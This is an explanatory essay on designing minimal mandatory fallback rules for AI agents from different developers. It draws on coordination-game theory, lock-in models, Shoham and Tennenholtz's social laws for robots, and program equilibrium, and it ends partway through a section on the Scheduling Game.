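# Minimal mandatory fallback rules for AI agents, with room for conventions that form in use

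## What a minimal core is and which two failures it should prevent

An AI agent is a program, today usually running on a large language model, that acts for a person or an organisation by doing things like buying, booking, scheduling or negotiating. When agents from different developers meet, they need a common way to deal with each other. One design for this is a minimal mandatory core, a small set of rules that every agent supports. It consists of a fallback rule for agents that share no richer convention and a procedure for changing that rule. Other conventions can form in use among the agents that need them.

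Suppose two hospitals in the same town each run a purchasing agent, and the agents come from different developers. Both hospitals need surgical gloves, and the supplier gives a discount on large orders, so the agents agree to pool their purchases. One of them must now place the joint order. The smaller hospital's agent proposed the pooling and follows the rule that the proposer places the order, so it orders. The larger hospital's agent follows the rule that the bigger buyer places the order, so it orders too, and the hospitals receive twice the gloves they need. If each agent had followed the other's rule, both would have waited and no gloves would have come. Either rule works when both agents follow it.

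The **core** is the small set of rules that every agent must support. It contains the **fallback**, which agents use when they share no richer convention or when one fails. For the hospitals, the fallback could be that each agent buys for its own hospital unless both have confirmed a common rule for joint orders. This forgoes the discount but avoids the double order. An **extension** is an optional rule or message format that some agents add, such as a way of splitting deliveries and invoices for pooled orders. The core also contains the **revision procedure**, the agreed way of changing the core's rules. It sets out who may propose a new fallback, how agents announce the version they support, and how long the old version stays in service.

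"Mandatory" here means that every agent must support the fallback, not that it must always use it. Two agents that share a good rule for joint orders can use it for years without ever buying separately. They only have to be able to buy separately when they meet an unfamiliar agent.

The hospital fallback also depends on confirmation. Neither agent in the story had detected a problem, so a fallback that took effect only after they detected a disagreement would have started after both orders had gone out. Even a very small core therefore needs some way for agents to compare what they support before they act.

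### Coordination games and conventions

Game theorists would call the hospitals' problem a coordination game, because each side's best action depends on what the other does and more than one combination of actions would suit both. The economist Thomas Schelling made such games a subject of study in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked students where and when they would go to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate beforehand. Many of them chose the clock at Grand Central Station at noon, according to the American Economic Association. Schelling called an answer that stands out in this way a focal point. He later told the Richmond Fed that he had designed the exercise to find out whether people could coordinate without communicating.

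In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis built on Schelling's work. One of his examples is a telephone call that drops. Both people want the connection back, and they get it only if one calls while the other waits. Lewis defines a coordination problem as a situation in which the parties' interests mostly coincide and there are at least two stable solutions. A solution is stable in his sense if any party who departed from it alone would do worse and nobody else would gain. Parties can reach a solution by agreement or by precedent. For example, if the original caller rang back last time, both may expect the same again.

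A convention is a regular way of acting that grows out of a run of such precedents and that each party follows because it expects the others to. Lewis's formal analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out in five clauses, is stricter. It requires that everyone conforms; that everyone expects everyone else to conform; that everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions; that everyone prefers general conformity, provided that at least all but one conform; and that some other regularity would have served in the same way. All of this must also be common knowledge, so that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Philosophers have attacked nearly every clause, but *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still describes Lewis's account as arguably the received view.

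Common knowledge is hard to establish among software agents that have never met. A mandatory core could come close to supplying it for a single rule. If the obligation is public and developers honour it, each agent can expect every other agent to support the fallback and to expect the same in return.

However, conventions can form without common knowledge and with little rationality. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, modelled a population in which different players meet repeatedly. Each player knows only part of what others did in the past, picks the best reply to that partial record, and occasionally makes a mistake. When mistakes are very rare, the population typically plays one solution almost all of the time in the long run. This is the main theoretical reason for thinking that extensions can be left to form in use. But the result only covers the long run, and duplicate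 deliveries like that of the gloves can still happen before a convention forms.

Precedent does not always settle the matter either. In Lewis's telephone example, suppose I rang you yesterday, the line dropped, and I rang back. Today you ring me and the line drops again. "The same person rings back" and "the original caller rings back" both fit yesterday's case, but today they pick out different people. If I follow one and you follow the other, we either both get busy signals or both wait for a call. This is **miscoordination**, in which each party follows a sensible rule but the rules are incompatible. Lewis thought people avoid it as often as they do because they mostly notice the same analogies and ignore the same far-fetched ones. Agents built on the same language model may well share that sense of which analogies are natural, but it seems unwise to count on this among agents from different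 developers.

### Lock-in

Standardising everything at the start, with one compulsory rule for joint orders, one invoice format and one negotiation procedure, can prevent miscoordination, but a poor first rule may then stay in place through lock-in. **Lock-in** is a state in which a worse convention persists because no agent gains by being the only one to abandon it.

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, gave the standard model of lock-in. Agents choose among technologies that each improve as more people adopt them. Small chance events give one technology an early lead, which makes it more attractive to the next adopter. The economy can end up on a path that may be inefficient and that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily change. Railway gauges show the same feedback. As the economic history article *Path Dependence* notes,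 a gauge is worth more to a railway when more connecting railways use it.

Whether a group can be trapped depends on what its members know. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, showed that an industry with complete information and identical preferences would not stay stuck on an inferior standard when a better one was available. With incomplete information it could, which they call excess inertia. A firm that would switch if the others did stays put because it cannot be sure they would follow. In a second paper, *Installed Base and Compatibility*, Farrell and Saloner (1986) considered a gradual transition as well. Those who move early bear a disproportionate share of the temporary incompatibility, which discourages anyone from going first. The opposite failure, in which a market moves too readily, is also possible because the new standard strands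 users of the old one once it wins.

Researchers disagree about how often bad lock-in happens in practice. The QWERTY keyboard is the famous case, and Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, report both sides. Paul David used it as an example of a market that settled on an inferior design, while Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the evidence and argued that markets will typically find the best available technology, so long as the benefits of changing exceed the costs. Farrell and Simcoe doubt that anyone can easily settle the dispute, since a clean test would need early leads to be randomly assigned to designs of clearly different quality. The models show that lock-in can happen even when each agent chooses sensibly, but not how often it does, so a designer of agent rules has to treat it as a risk of unknown size.

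A more practical reason to keep the core small is that a large one is hard to agree on. Each developer wants its own format to become the standard. Farrell and Simcoe treat this as a coordination game with a private prize for whoever gets their way, and the parties push harder as the prize grows. Committees that work by consensus can then stall for a long time. One solution committees have found is to standardise only the parts they can compromise on and leave room for "vendor specific options" in the rest. The result is more or less a core with extensions, although committees often adopt it only because they are deadlocked.

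### How a better fallback makes change easier

In a simple model, a better fallback helps with both failures, even though they seem to need opposite remedies, since more compulsion prevents mismatches and less compulsion keeps options open. The model and its numbers are only illustrative and don't come from a published study.

Agents meet in random pairs. Two agents that both use the old convention get *a* each. Two that both use the new one get *b* each, and *b* is larger than *a*. When an old user meets a new user they have nothing richer in common, so they use the fallback and get *f* each, which is less than *a*. Let *x* be the share of the population that uses the new convention. On average an old user then gets

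(1 − *x*)*a* + *xf*

and a new user gets

*xb* + (1 − *x*)*f*.

Switching pays when the new user's average is the higher of the two, that is, when *x*(*b* − *f*) exceeds (1 − *x*)(*a* − *f*). Solving for *x* gives the **tipping share**, the share that must use the new convention before switching to it pays for the rest:

*x* = (*a* − *f*) / (*a* + *b* − 2*f*).

When *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, a mismatch produces nothing of value if *f* = 0. The fallback preserves half of the old convention's value if *f* = 1 and three quarters if *f* = 1.5.

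| Value of the fallback, *f* | Tipping share | What a lone switcher loses per meeting, *a* − *f* | What a shared new convention adds to the fallback, *b* − *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 33% | 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 25% | 0.5 | 1.5 |

So a better fallback makes each mismatch less harmful and also lowers the share of switchers that a better convention needs. The third column shows why: the first agent to switch meets almost only old users and gets *f* where it used to get *a*. A good fallback reduces this burden on early movers, which Farrell and Saloner described, and reduces the loss for stragglers at the end of the transition by the same amount.

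Improving the fallback favours only the better convention. If *a* and *b* were equal, the tipping share would be 50% whatever the fallback was worth. A better fallback makes it easier for a population to move to the new convention and harder to slide back. The share of agents who must return to the old convention to cause a slide back rises from 60% at *f* = 0 to 75% at *f* = 1.5.

Lewis did similar arithmetic for a single person deciding whether to follow others. In one of his games, the better solution pays both players 3 and the worse one pays both 1, but if the first player tries for the better solution and the second does not, both lose 26. The first player should try only if he is more than 90% confident that the second will too. If a fallback worth 0 replaced the loss of 26 and the rest of the game stayed the same, that threshold would fall to 25%. Fear of the losses from a failed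 attempt may be much of what keeps sensible agents on a mediocre convention.

Chance can also carry a population past the tipping share. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, let players keep making random errors indefinitely and found that this drastically reduces the set of outcomes that survive in the long run. In the illustration, random errors would move the population from old to new more easily than back, because the first switch needs 40% of agents to err and the reverse needs 60%. But among 1,000 agents, the switch to the new convention would still take about 400 simultaneous errors at *f* = 0 and 250 at *f* = 1.5, which is too many to rely on in either case.

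Random matching is the least reliable assumption. An agent's choice depends on the share of its own partners that have switched, so a dozen hospitals that trade mainly with one another can switch together while the rest of the market does not. (Researchers have since measured tipping shares in groups of language models as well.) The formula also assumes that a fallback already exists and that everyone supports it, which is not the case when the core itself changes. An agent that supports only the old core and one that supports only the new core share no fallback, so their *f* is whatever results from an unmanaged mismatch. The revision procedure has to make up for this, for instance by requiring agents to support both versions for a time.

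### What it costs to agree, and to support both

A good fallback can discourage agents from working out something better, as the last column of the table shows. Suppose that two agents that share only the fallback could work out an extension worth *b*, but doing so would take each of them some time, computation or risk. If they will meet only once, the extension is worth working out only when that burden is below *b* − *f*. With *b* = 3, they would accept a burden of up to 3 at *f* = 0, but only up to 1.5 at *f* = 1.5. An extension with a burden of 2 would therefore form without the fallback but not with it. Lewis made the underlying point about people, who do without agreement when the burden of talking outweighs the value of a better chance of coordinating. His example is conspirators who are being followed.

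The agents themselves don't lose by this, because the 1.5 they get from the fallback is more than the 1 they would net from an extension worth 3 that costs 2. If they expect to meet many times, they can spread the cost over all the meetings, and ten meetings would justify a cost of up to 15 even at *f* = 1.5. The loss falls on later pairs, because an extension that one pair works out may be useful to hundreds of others, and the first pair has no reason to count that benefit. A good fallback can therefore leave a population with fewer experiments than its members would have wanted.

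Agents can also avoid the tipping problem by supporting both conventions, which economists call multi-homing. Farrell and Simcoe give the example of shops that accept several payment cards. An agent that supports both conventions gets *a* from old users and *b* from new ones, and never has to use the fallback with either, but it has to maintain both. If the upkeep is 0.3 per meeting, the first agent to add the new convention loses 0.3 per meeting, while a lone switcher in the table loses between 0.5 and 2. An agent starts to gain from adding the new convention once 10% of the agents it meets can use it, at *f* = 0, or 20% at *f* = 1.5.

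The same upkeep determines when an agent can drop the old convention. At *f* = 0, the convention is worth keeping until fewer than 15% of partners are limited to it. At *f* = 1.5, an agent can drop it when 60% still are, because falling back with them loses only half a point per meeting. This benefits the agent but hurts those partners, who lose the same half point and have no say in the decision.

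The burden of double support also accumulates. Farrell and Simcoe cite an estimate that a typical laptop implements between 250 and 500 different compatibility standards, and they note that a converter or a single common system becomes more efficient as the cost of joining each system rises. A mandatory fallback is itself a form of double support, since every agent must support it alongside whatever it normally uses, and this is the strongest reason for keeping the core small. The internet's basic protocols, TCP/IP, are an encouraging precedent. Farrell and Simcoe say that they arguably work as a converter, because very different platforms and applications can connect over very different physical networks as long as every machine runs TCP/IP.

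### Rules about messages and rules about behaviour

TCP/IP governs how machines exchange data but not what they should do with it. The hospital fallback, "each buys for its own hospital", is a rule about what agents should do. A core can include either kind of rule, but we should expect quite different things from it in each case.

A message rule determines what counts as a well-formed message. For example, it may require an order to contain a product code, a quantity and a delivery date. Current agent software consists largely of such rules. In *Beyond Message Passing*, Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 18 agent protocols and sorted what each provides into transport (whether the message arrives), syntax (whether the receiver can parse it) and meaning (whether both sides understand it alike). They found the first two increasingly mature and the third weak. Two of the best-known protocols,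 Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Google's Agent2Agent (A2A), ensure that a message is well formed, but not that two agents interpret the request in it the same way. A human travel agent asked to book a flight to Springfield would ask which Springfield. The protocols have no built-in step for asking such questions, so developers handle them in prompts and application-specific code, which other developers' agents cannot see.

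The hospitals could have the same problem. An order for "500" passes every format check, whether the sender meant boxes or pairs. A fallback made only of message rules would let the two agents exchange that number correctly even if they disagreed about the unit.

A behaviour rule determines what an agent does, such as who places the order, who gives way, and what happens if a negotiation ends without agreement. The double order was a failure of behaviour, and a better message format alone would not have prevented it. The format could have helped indirectly by giving the agents a standard way to ask which rule the other follows.

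Agents' interests may diverge over behaviour rules, a problem that message rules mostly avoid because hardly anyone gains by sending an order that the supplier cannot parse. In one version of the telephone example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the caller pays, so each person would rather the other rang. Each still prefers paying to not talking, so a fixed rule that the original caller rings back would hold without enforcement. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so every agent would have a reason to break a core rule that simply told it to cooperate. Sugden, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that reciprocity might still emerge as a convention when the same parties meet repeatedly. Program games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before acting,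 offer another way to get cooperation. For two strangers who meet once and cannot inspect each other, the safer fallback is one that each would follow out of its own interest, such as buying one's own gloves.

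## Minimal social laws for robots that share a space

The hospitals' fallback forbids either agent to place a joint order until both have confirmed who places it. Each hospital can still get its gloves whatever the other does, because its agent may buy for it alone. In the early 1990s Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz, computer scientists then at Stanford, built a theory around prohibitions like this. A social law, in their sense, forbids some actions in advance so that every agent can reach its goals whatever the other law-abiding agents do. *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1992) presents a general model, and *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995) works through a case with mobile robots.

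A project at Stanford planned to put about a hundred mobile robots in a new building, with members of the department each programming their own. No single programmer could have controlled them all, and whoever tried would have had to reprogram them whenever a robot came or went. If every programmer did as they pleased, the robots would have to negotiate or call a central controller at every near-collision. A rule that each robot keeps to the right of the path prevents head-on collisions without negotiation or a central controller. Shoham and Tennenholtz placed laws on a scale from one that dictates every move to an empty one, and looked for something in between.

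### What makes a law useful

In the formal model, an agent is always in one of a set of states and picks an action from a fixed list. A constraint is a pair (*a*, *φ*) that forbids action *a* in every state where condition *φ* holds. For example, a constraint could forbid "move left" whenever the robot is on an odd row. A social law is a set of constraints, with at most one for each action.

The designer then marks some states as focal states, which an agent may need to travel between. A plan is legal if it picks a permitted action in every state. A law is **useful** if, for any two focal states *s*₁ and *s*₂, some legal plan is certain to take an agent from *s*₁ to *s*₂, whichever permitted actions the other agents take. Each extra prohibition makes the other agents more predictable, but it also removes a move that the agent might need. A law that forbade all motion would prevent every collision,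 but it would not be useful because no agent could travel between focal states.

Finding a useful law can be hard. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means a computer can check a proposed law fairly quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. In *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions*, Galimullin and Kuijer later showed that the problem stays NP-complete when the conditions come from a much richer logic that can express what agents are able to achieve.

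Shoham and Tennenholtz didn't think this result was entirely negative, because the designer solves the problem once, before the agents start. That defence is weaker for a core that comes with a revision procedure, since the designer faces the problem again at each revision. Shoham and Tennenholtz also found cases that a computer can solve efficiently. In one, an agent's state splits into a few components, such as a robot's location and the position of its arm, and only a handful of laws affect each component. So a core is probably easier to design and revise if its rules don't interact much. People can also often see that a law works without any search, just as they can see that keeping right prevents head-on crashes without simulating every driver's route.

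### Robots on a grid

The 1995 case study places robots on an *n* by *n* grid, which could represent the aisles of a warehouse. In each time step, a robot moves to a neighbouring cell or stays put, and two robots collide if they are in the same cell. Robots receive target cells at unpredictable times. Restarting after a stop takes extra time and energy.

The first law assumes that robots can't detect each other. Every robot follows the same loop, which snakes through all the cells, and never stops. The robots all move at the same speed, so they can't collide. But on a 100 by 100 grid, a robot needs 9,999 moves to reach the cell just behind it on the loop.

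The second law assumes that a robot can detect others in adjacent cells. The obvious rule to borrow from the road, giving way to the right, soon leads to deadlock: if four robots reach a crossing together, each waits for the one on its right. Shoham and Tennenholtz instead laid a coarse grid of one-way streets over the fine one. It works as follows:

1. Robots move right on odd rows of the coarse grid and left on even rows. They move down on odd columns and up on even ones.
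2. At a junction, the robot that arrived first goes first. If two arrive together, the one on the column has priority.
3. A robot may turn only a small fixed number of times before it leaves the streets for the block that contains its target.
4. Inside the block, it enters at a fixed cell, drives along one row, and waits long enough for others to finish. It then heads for a fixed corner by a route of its own choice, but in an exact number of steps, and leaves by a fixed path.

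The exact number of steps prevents collisions inside a block. A robot that set out earlier is always closer to the corner than one that set out later, so the two can never be in the same cell at the same time, whichever routes they choose.

A journey that would take *t* steps on an empty grid then takes at most *t* + 2*n* steps, plus an amount that becomes negligible on large grids. A trip as long as the side of the grid can therefore take about three times as long as it would without other robots, though long trips use almost no extra energy. The result holds only if there are few robots relative to the size of the grid. The side of each block, measured in cells, is twice the number of robots, so ten robots need blocks of 20 by 20 cells. Shoham and Tennenholtz wanted robots to come and go without anyone reprogramming the rest, but the designer still has to set a maximum number of robots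 in advance.

### Two laws for the same ring

Both grid laws are useful, but one leaves the robots far more freedom. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, asked how a designer should choose among useful laws. In their smallest case, robots move between stations on a ring, and each can see whether the two stations ahead of it and the two behind it are occupied. One law, which we can call the one-way law, requires every robot to move clockwise at every step. Another, the look-back law, always permits a clockwise move, but also lets a robot stay where it is if the station directly behind it is empty, and move back if both stations behind it are empty.

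Suppose the ring has eight stations, numbered clockwise, with robots at 1, 2 and 6.

| Robot at station | Stations behind it | One-way law permits | Look-back law permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 and 7 are empty | forward | forward, stay, back |
| 2 | 1 is occupied | forward | forward |
| 6 | 5 and 4 are empty | forward | forward, stay, back |

The one-way law allows one possible next position for the whole ring, while the look-back law allows nine, none of which involves a collision. Under the look-back law, the robot at 2 moves to 3, the robot at 1 ends up at 8, 1 or 2, and the robot at 6 ends up at 5, 6 or 7. If the robot at 1 is heading for station 8, it needs seven moves under the one-way law and one under the look-back law.

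One law is less restrictive than another if it permits everything the other does and more. A useful law is **minimal** if no other useful law is less restrictive. The one-way law is not minimal, because the look-back law is less restrictive and still useful. The look-back law is minimal. For example, letting a robot stay put with another directly behind it would be safe only if the follower lost its right to move forward, so the new law would not be less restrictive.

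A law's simplicity depends on how many kinds of situation a robot has to tell apart to follow it. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz group together all the states in which a law permits the same actions. One law is simpler than another if it merges some of the other's groups without splitting any. The one-way law has one group and the look-back law has three. A robot with a broken rear sensor can't distinguish the look-back law's groups, but it can still follow the one-way law.

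Minimality helps when goals or abilities change, because a robot with a new task may find a permitted plan without anyone changing the law. Simplicity helps when sensors are poor or faulty, and Fitoussi and Tennenholtz expect simple laws to be quicker to learn and shorter to write down. Their example is a two-lane country road, where drivers may normally overtake if nobody is coming the other way. At night with unreliable headlamps, drivers can't tell whether anyone is coming, so a ban on overtaking would probably be better.

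On the ring, no law is both minimal and simple, because a designer can always simplify a law with several groups into a one-way law and can always loosen a useful law with only one group. On the grid, however, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz proved that a variant of an earlier traffic law is both. Robots move right along the bottom row, then up or left as they choose until they reach the top left corner, then down the left column. The top row and the column next to the left edge are one-way. All laps have the same length, which is 36 steps on a ten-by-ten grid, compared with 100 for the snake. Robots that start at different points of the lap stay at different points, so they cannot collide.

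I think the most useful lesson for a minimal core comes from mixing robots on the ring.

A robot without rear sensors can move clockwise forever among robots that use the look-back law's extra freedoms. It obeys the law even though it cannot look behind itself, and the others keep out of its way because they can. Clockwise motion is the fallback, and stopping and reversing are extensions for better-equipped robots.

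Fitoussi and Tennenholtz's second case, in which computer processes have to agree on a value of 0 or 1 by a deadline, has a similar structure. Under the strict law, one process, the "general", sends a value in the first round and all the others adopt it. Under the minimal law, any process may go first as long as it sends its own initial value, and the processes adopt the majority of the first values sent. As a fallback, the general has to send a value only if no other process has done so by one round before the deadline. The proof assumes that no process fails.

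Loosening a law can also do harm. Suppose agent 1 may only do *a*, agent 2 may do *a* or *b*, and the one bad combination is agent 1 doing *b* while agent 2 does *a*. If the designer now lets agent 1 do *b*, the law is still useful because agent 2 can protect itself by doing *b*, but agent 2 loses its guarantee if it keeps doing *a*. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz therefore defined a variant of minimality in which a loosening counts only if every plan that guaranteed an agent's goal still does so. A revision procedure needs a test like this because agents on the old version won't adjust their plans. The test may take a lot of computation, since even deciding whether a law stays useful after the designer lifts a single prohibition is NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems).

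Neither criterion determines whether the robots should go clockwise or anti-clockwise. The mirror image of the look-back law is just as minimal, so two developers could each design a law that works on its own but sends robots in the opposite direction to the other's. Robots at stations 1 and 3 that follow opposite versions may both move to station 2 and crash.

### Conventions that robots learn for themselves

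Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, studied how agents might settle such a choice when no designer can make it for them. In their example, robots have worked in a manufacturing plant for five years when new parts arrive. The robots can assemble the parts with either of two attachment widgets, but two robots that use different widgets face a high conversion cost. The widgets came out after the robots were programmed, so the designer could not have told them which to use and could only have given them a general rule for learning from experience.

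Shoham and Tennenholtz tested a rule called highest cumulative reward. In each round, two randomly chosen agents meet and each picks one of two options. Both get 1 if they match and −1 if they don't. Each agent adds up what each option has earned it within its memory, and switches if the other option has the higher total. For instance, an agent that has only used option A, with one match and three mismatches, has a total of −2 for A and 0 for B, so it switches to B. The agent needs no information about the rest of the population.

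They proved that, given enough rounds, agents using this rule will reach a shared convention with a probability arbitrarily close to 1 and will never leave it. They also proved that no rule relying only on an agent's own experience can guarantee a convention among *n* agents in fewer than roughly *n* log *n* rounds. Agents that start with the losing option can't change until they are randomly drawn, and the last few can wait a long time.

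In the simulations, the rule came close to this limit when agents remembered about the last 2*n* to 3*n* rounds. With a memory of 3*n* rounds, all agents agreed in fewer than 3*n* log *n* rounds. By that formula, going from 100 to 1,000 agents multiplies the number of rounds by 15, but each agent takes part in only 1.5 times as many meetings. So a larger population may not make agreement much harder, at least when agents meet at random.

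A longer memory did not always help. In one experiment, Shoham and Tennenholtz ran 4,000 trials with 100 agents and 800 rounds each, or about 16 meetings per agent. When agents remembered everything, more than 85% of them agreed by the end in 3,010 trials. When agents wiped their memory each time they switched choices, they reached that level in 3,298. Old observations are misleading because the partners they describe may have switched since. A very short memory also hurt, because it gave agents too small a sample. Agents that updated their choice less often converged more slowly, and once the gap between updates exceeded about 100 rounds, they did better by forgetting everything from before the last gap.

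Adding options slowed convergence only moderately. The number of options had to more than quadruple before the number of successful trials halved. Ashery (2024) reports in *The Dynamics of Social Conventions in LLM populations* that populations of language models can also develop shared norms without explicit programming.

These results support leaving some conventions to form in use, but only where mistakes do little harm. If the population starts evenly split, about half of the first meetings are mismatches. With widgets, each mismatch means a conversion, but on the ring it could mean a crash. Even with full memory, about a quarter of the trials had not reached 85% agreement after 800 rounds.

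The guarantee that agents never leave a convention also keeps them from moving to a better one. If a better widget came out a year later, agents that had settled on the old one would keep earning 1 per meeting and would have no reason to try the new one. Young's model, by contrast, includes occasional mistakes that can move a population to another convention. The proof also covers two good conventions only when they are equally good, so it doesn't show that agents would find the better of two unequal ones. The learning rule can also be too slow where interests conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma it eventually leads to cooperation, but Shoham and Tennenholtz found it too inefficient there to be useful for most practical applications.

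### Unknown goals and disobedient agents

A designed law avoids the early mismatches, but the designer has to know what the agents will need to do. Suppose a robot on the ring has to stand at a station for ten steps to assemble a part. The one-way law never lets it stop, and the look-back law lets it stay only until another robot comes up behind it. Both laws still count as useful, because the goals the designer listed are only to reach stations, not to stay at them. For the grid, Shoham and Tennenholtz suggested setting aside special areas for assembly, which means changing the law.

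This problem is worse for agents from different developers, who may not know each other's goals or disclose their own. A minimal law is probably the better choice here because it leaves more room for goals that nobody listed, but it doesn't guarantee that agents can achieve any of them.

The theory also assumes that every agent obeys. Shoham and Tennenholtz asked how vulnerable such a society would be to rogue agents, and Fitoussi and Tennenholtz noted that a robot with a failed sensor might break the law by accident. Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that when each agent has a different designer, obeying some laws may be irrational, so he studied stable laws, which agents have no rational reason to break.

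The duty to move on when another robot is directly behind is probably stable in this sense, since a robot that ignores it gets hit. Another law that Shoham and Tennenholtz mention, returning shared tools to their places, is different because a robot saves time by leaving a tool where it last used it, while whoever needs the tool next loses time.

Other researchers have tried to let the designer know less in advance by generating norms while the system runs. *IRON*, by Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, presents a program that looks for norms that are effective, meaning they ensure coordination, and necessary, meaning they don't over-regulate. The program was successful in tests on simulated car traffic. *Minimality and Simplicity in the On-line Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems*, by the same team, applies the two criteria from 2000 to norms generated this way.

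Generating norms at run time could help with goals and situations that the designer did not foresee, but it does not ensure that agents comply. If the program has to observe conflicts before it can prevent them, it is better suited to simulated cars than to real ones. Each new norm also has to reach every agent, including those that their developers no longer update.

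## Programs that renegotiate from a default

A robot cannot check in advance whether another developer's robot will obey a social law, but software agents may be able to, because one program can read another before it acts. In program games, players submit such programs instead of choosing actions themselves. Tennenholtz (2004) based *Program equilibrium* on the observation that a program is both a set of instructions to run and a file that other programs can read and compare.

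In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld uses a prisoner's dilemma in which each player either keeps 1 or gives the other player 3. If both give, both get 3, and if both keep, both get 1. If only one gives, the giver gets nothing and the other player gets 4. A player always gets 1 more by keeping than by giving, so two players who choose directly will both keep (defect), even though they would rather both give (cooperate).

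Tennenholtz's solution is a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both get 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither gains by changing programs alone. The pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the program game, called a program equilibrium.

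Requiring programs to be exact copies is a poor basis for cooperation between developers. As Oesterheld points out, one extra space would break cooperation. So would wording the same rule differently, as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Two developers who both want to cooperate would then each get a payoff of 1. To avoid this, they would have to agree on the program's full text in advance and update it together.

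Program games also have many equilibria. Two programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than the punishment payoff, which is 1 here. For instance, one program could always cooperate while the other cooperates 60% of the time, for payoffs of 1.8 and 3.4. Reading each other's code makes cooperation possible, but the players still have to settle on one form of cooperation.

### Why simulation needs a base case

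A program could respond to the other program's behaviour instead of its text. The obvious way is to run the other program against this one and copy what it does. But if both players submit such a program, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on forever.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a small change. His program, which we can call the *ε*-grounded program, works as follows:

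1. With a small probability *ε*, cooperate without looking at the other program.
2. Otherwise, simulate what the other program does against this one.
3. Do the same.

When two copies meet, each new simulation has a probability *ε* of stopping at step 1, so the chain eventually ends. The last program in the chain cooperates, and every program above it copies that move. Both players therefore always cooperate, even though each does so unconditionally only with probability *ε*. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move.

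The program can only discourage defection if *ε* is not too large. Suppose the other player's program cooperates with probability *q*. The *ε*-grounded program then cooperates with probability *ε* + (1 − *ε*)*q*, and the other player expects

(1 − *q*) + 3[*ε* + (1 − *ε*)*q*] = 1 + 3*ε* + (2 − 3*ε*)*q*.

This rises with *q* when *ε* is below 2/3, so full cooperation is the best reply. At exactly 2/3 the other player is indifferent, and above 2/3 defection is the best reply.

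Against a program that always defects, the *ε*-grounded program cooperates by mistake with probability *ε*. Its expected payoff is 1 − *ε*, which is *ε* less than it would get by always defecting, and the defector's expected payoff is 1 + 3*ε*. With *ε* = 0.01, these payoffs are 0.99 and 1.03.

A smaller *ε* reduces this loss but makes the program slower. Two copies need (1 − *ε*)/*ε* simulations on average, which is 9 when *ε* = 0.1 and 99 when *ε* = 0.01. Oesterheld suggests that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and skip most of this work.

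The base case in step 1 is itself a small fallback rule, and it has a surprisingly large effect. If both developers had chosen "defect" for step 1, every chain would end in defection and both programs would always defect. If one had chosen "cooperate" and the other "defect", each program would cooperate about half the time, depending on where its chain stopped. So two developers need to use the same base action as well as the same three steps.

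The two agents do not need the same program, though. A program that simulates the other and copies its move will finish against an *ε*-grounded one, because only one of the two has to stop the chain of simulations. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presents programs that look for a mathematical proof about how the other will act. These programs can cooperate without identical source code and never cooperate with a program that defects against them. *Robust* means that harmless differences in the code don't prevent cooperation.

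*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that the *ε*-grounded program cooperates with several proof-based programs, so developers could choose either method. But it also describes a stricter program that cooperates only if its counterpart would defect against an unconditional defector with at least a certain probability. If that threshold is above 1 − *ε*, the *ε*-grounded program fails the test because it occasionally cooperates unconditionally. The stricter program then defects and the *ε*-grounded one nearly always copies it, even though both developers wanted cooperation and wrote sensible programs.

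The method also works badly with more than two players. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explain in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that with three players, each simulation starts 2 − 2*ε* new ones on average. At *ε* = 0.01, the tenth level would have about 900 simulations. The number shrinks from level to level only if *ε* is above one half, but the program is then very easy to exploit.

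### The Scheduling Game

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but people negotiating an agreement often want different things from it. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) study this problem in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, using the Scheduling Game. Two people's AI assistants negotiate a meeting time, and the meeting takes place only if both assistants pick the same slot. Player 1 prefers slot 1 and player 2 prefers slot 2, but both would rather meet at slot 3 than not at all.

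| Payoffs to players 1 and 2 | Player 2 picks slot 1 | Player 2 picks slot 2 | Player 2 picks slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 picks slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 picks slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 might expect player 2 to submit a program that picks slot 1 if the other program reads "always slot 1", and slot 2 otherwise. This would be reasonable because it holds out for slot 2 against flexible programs and avoids a pointless clash with inflexible ones.

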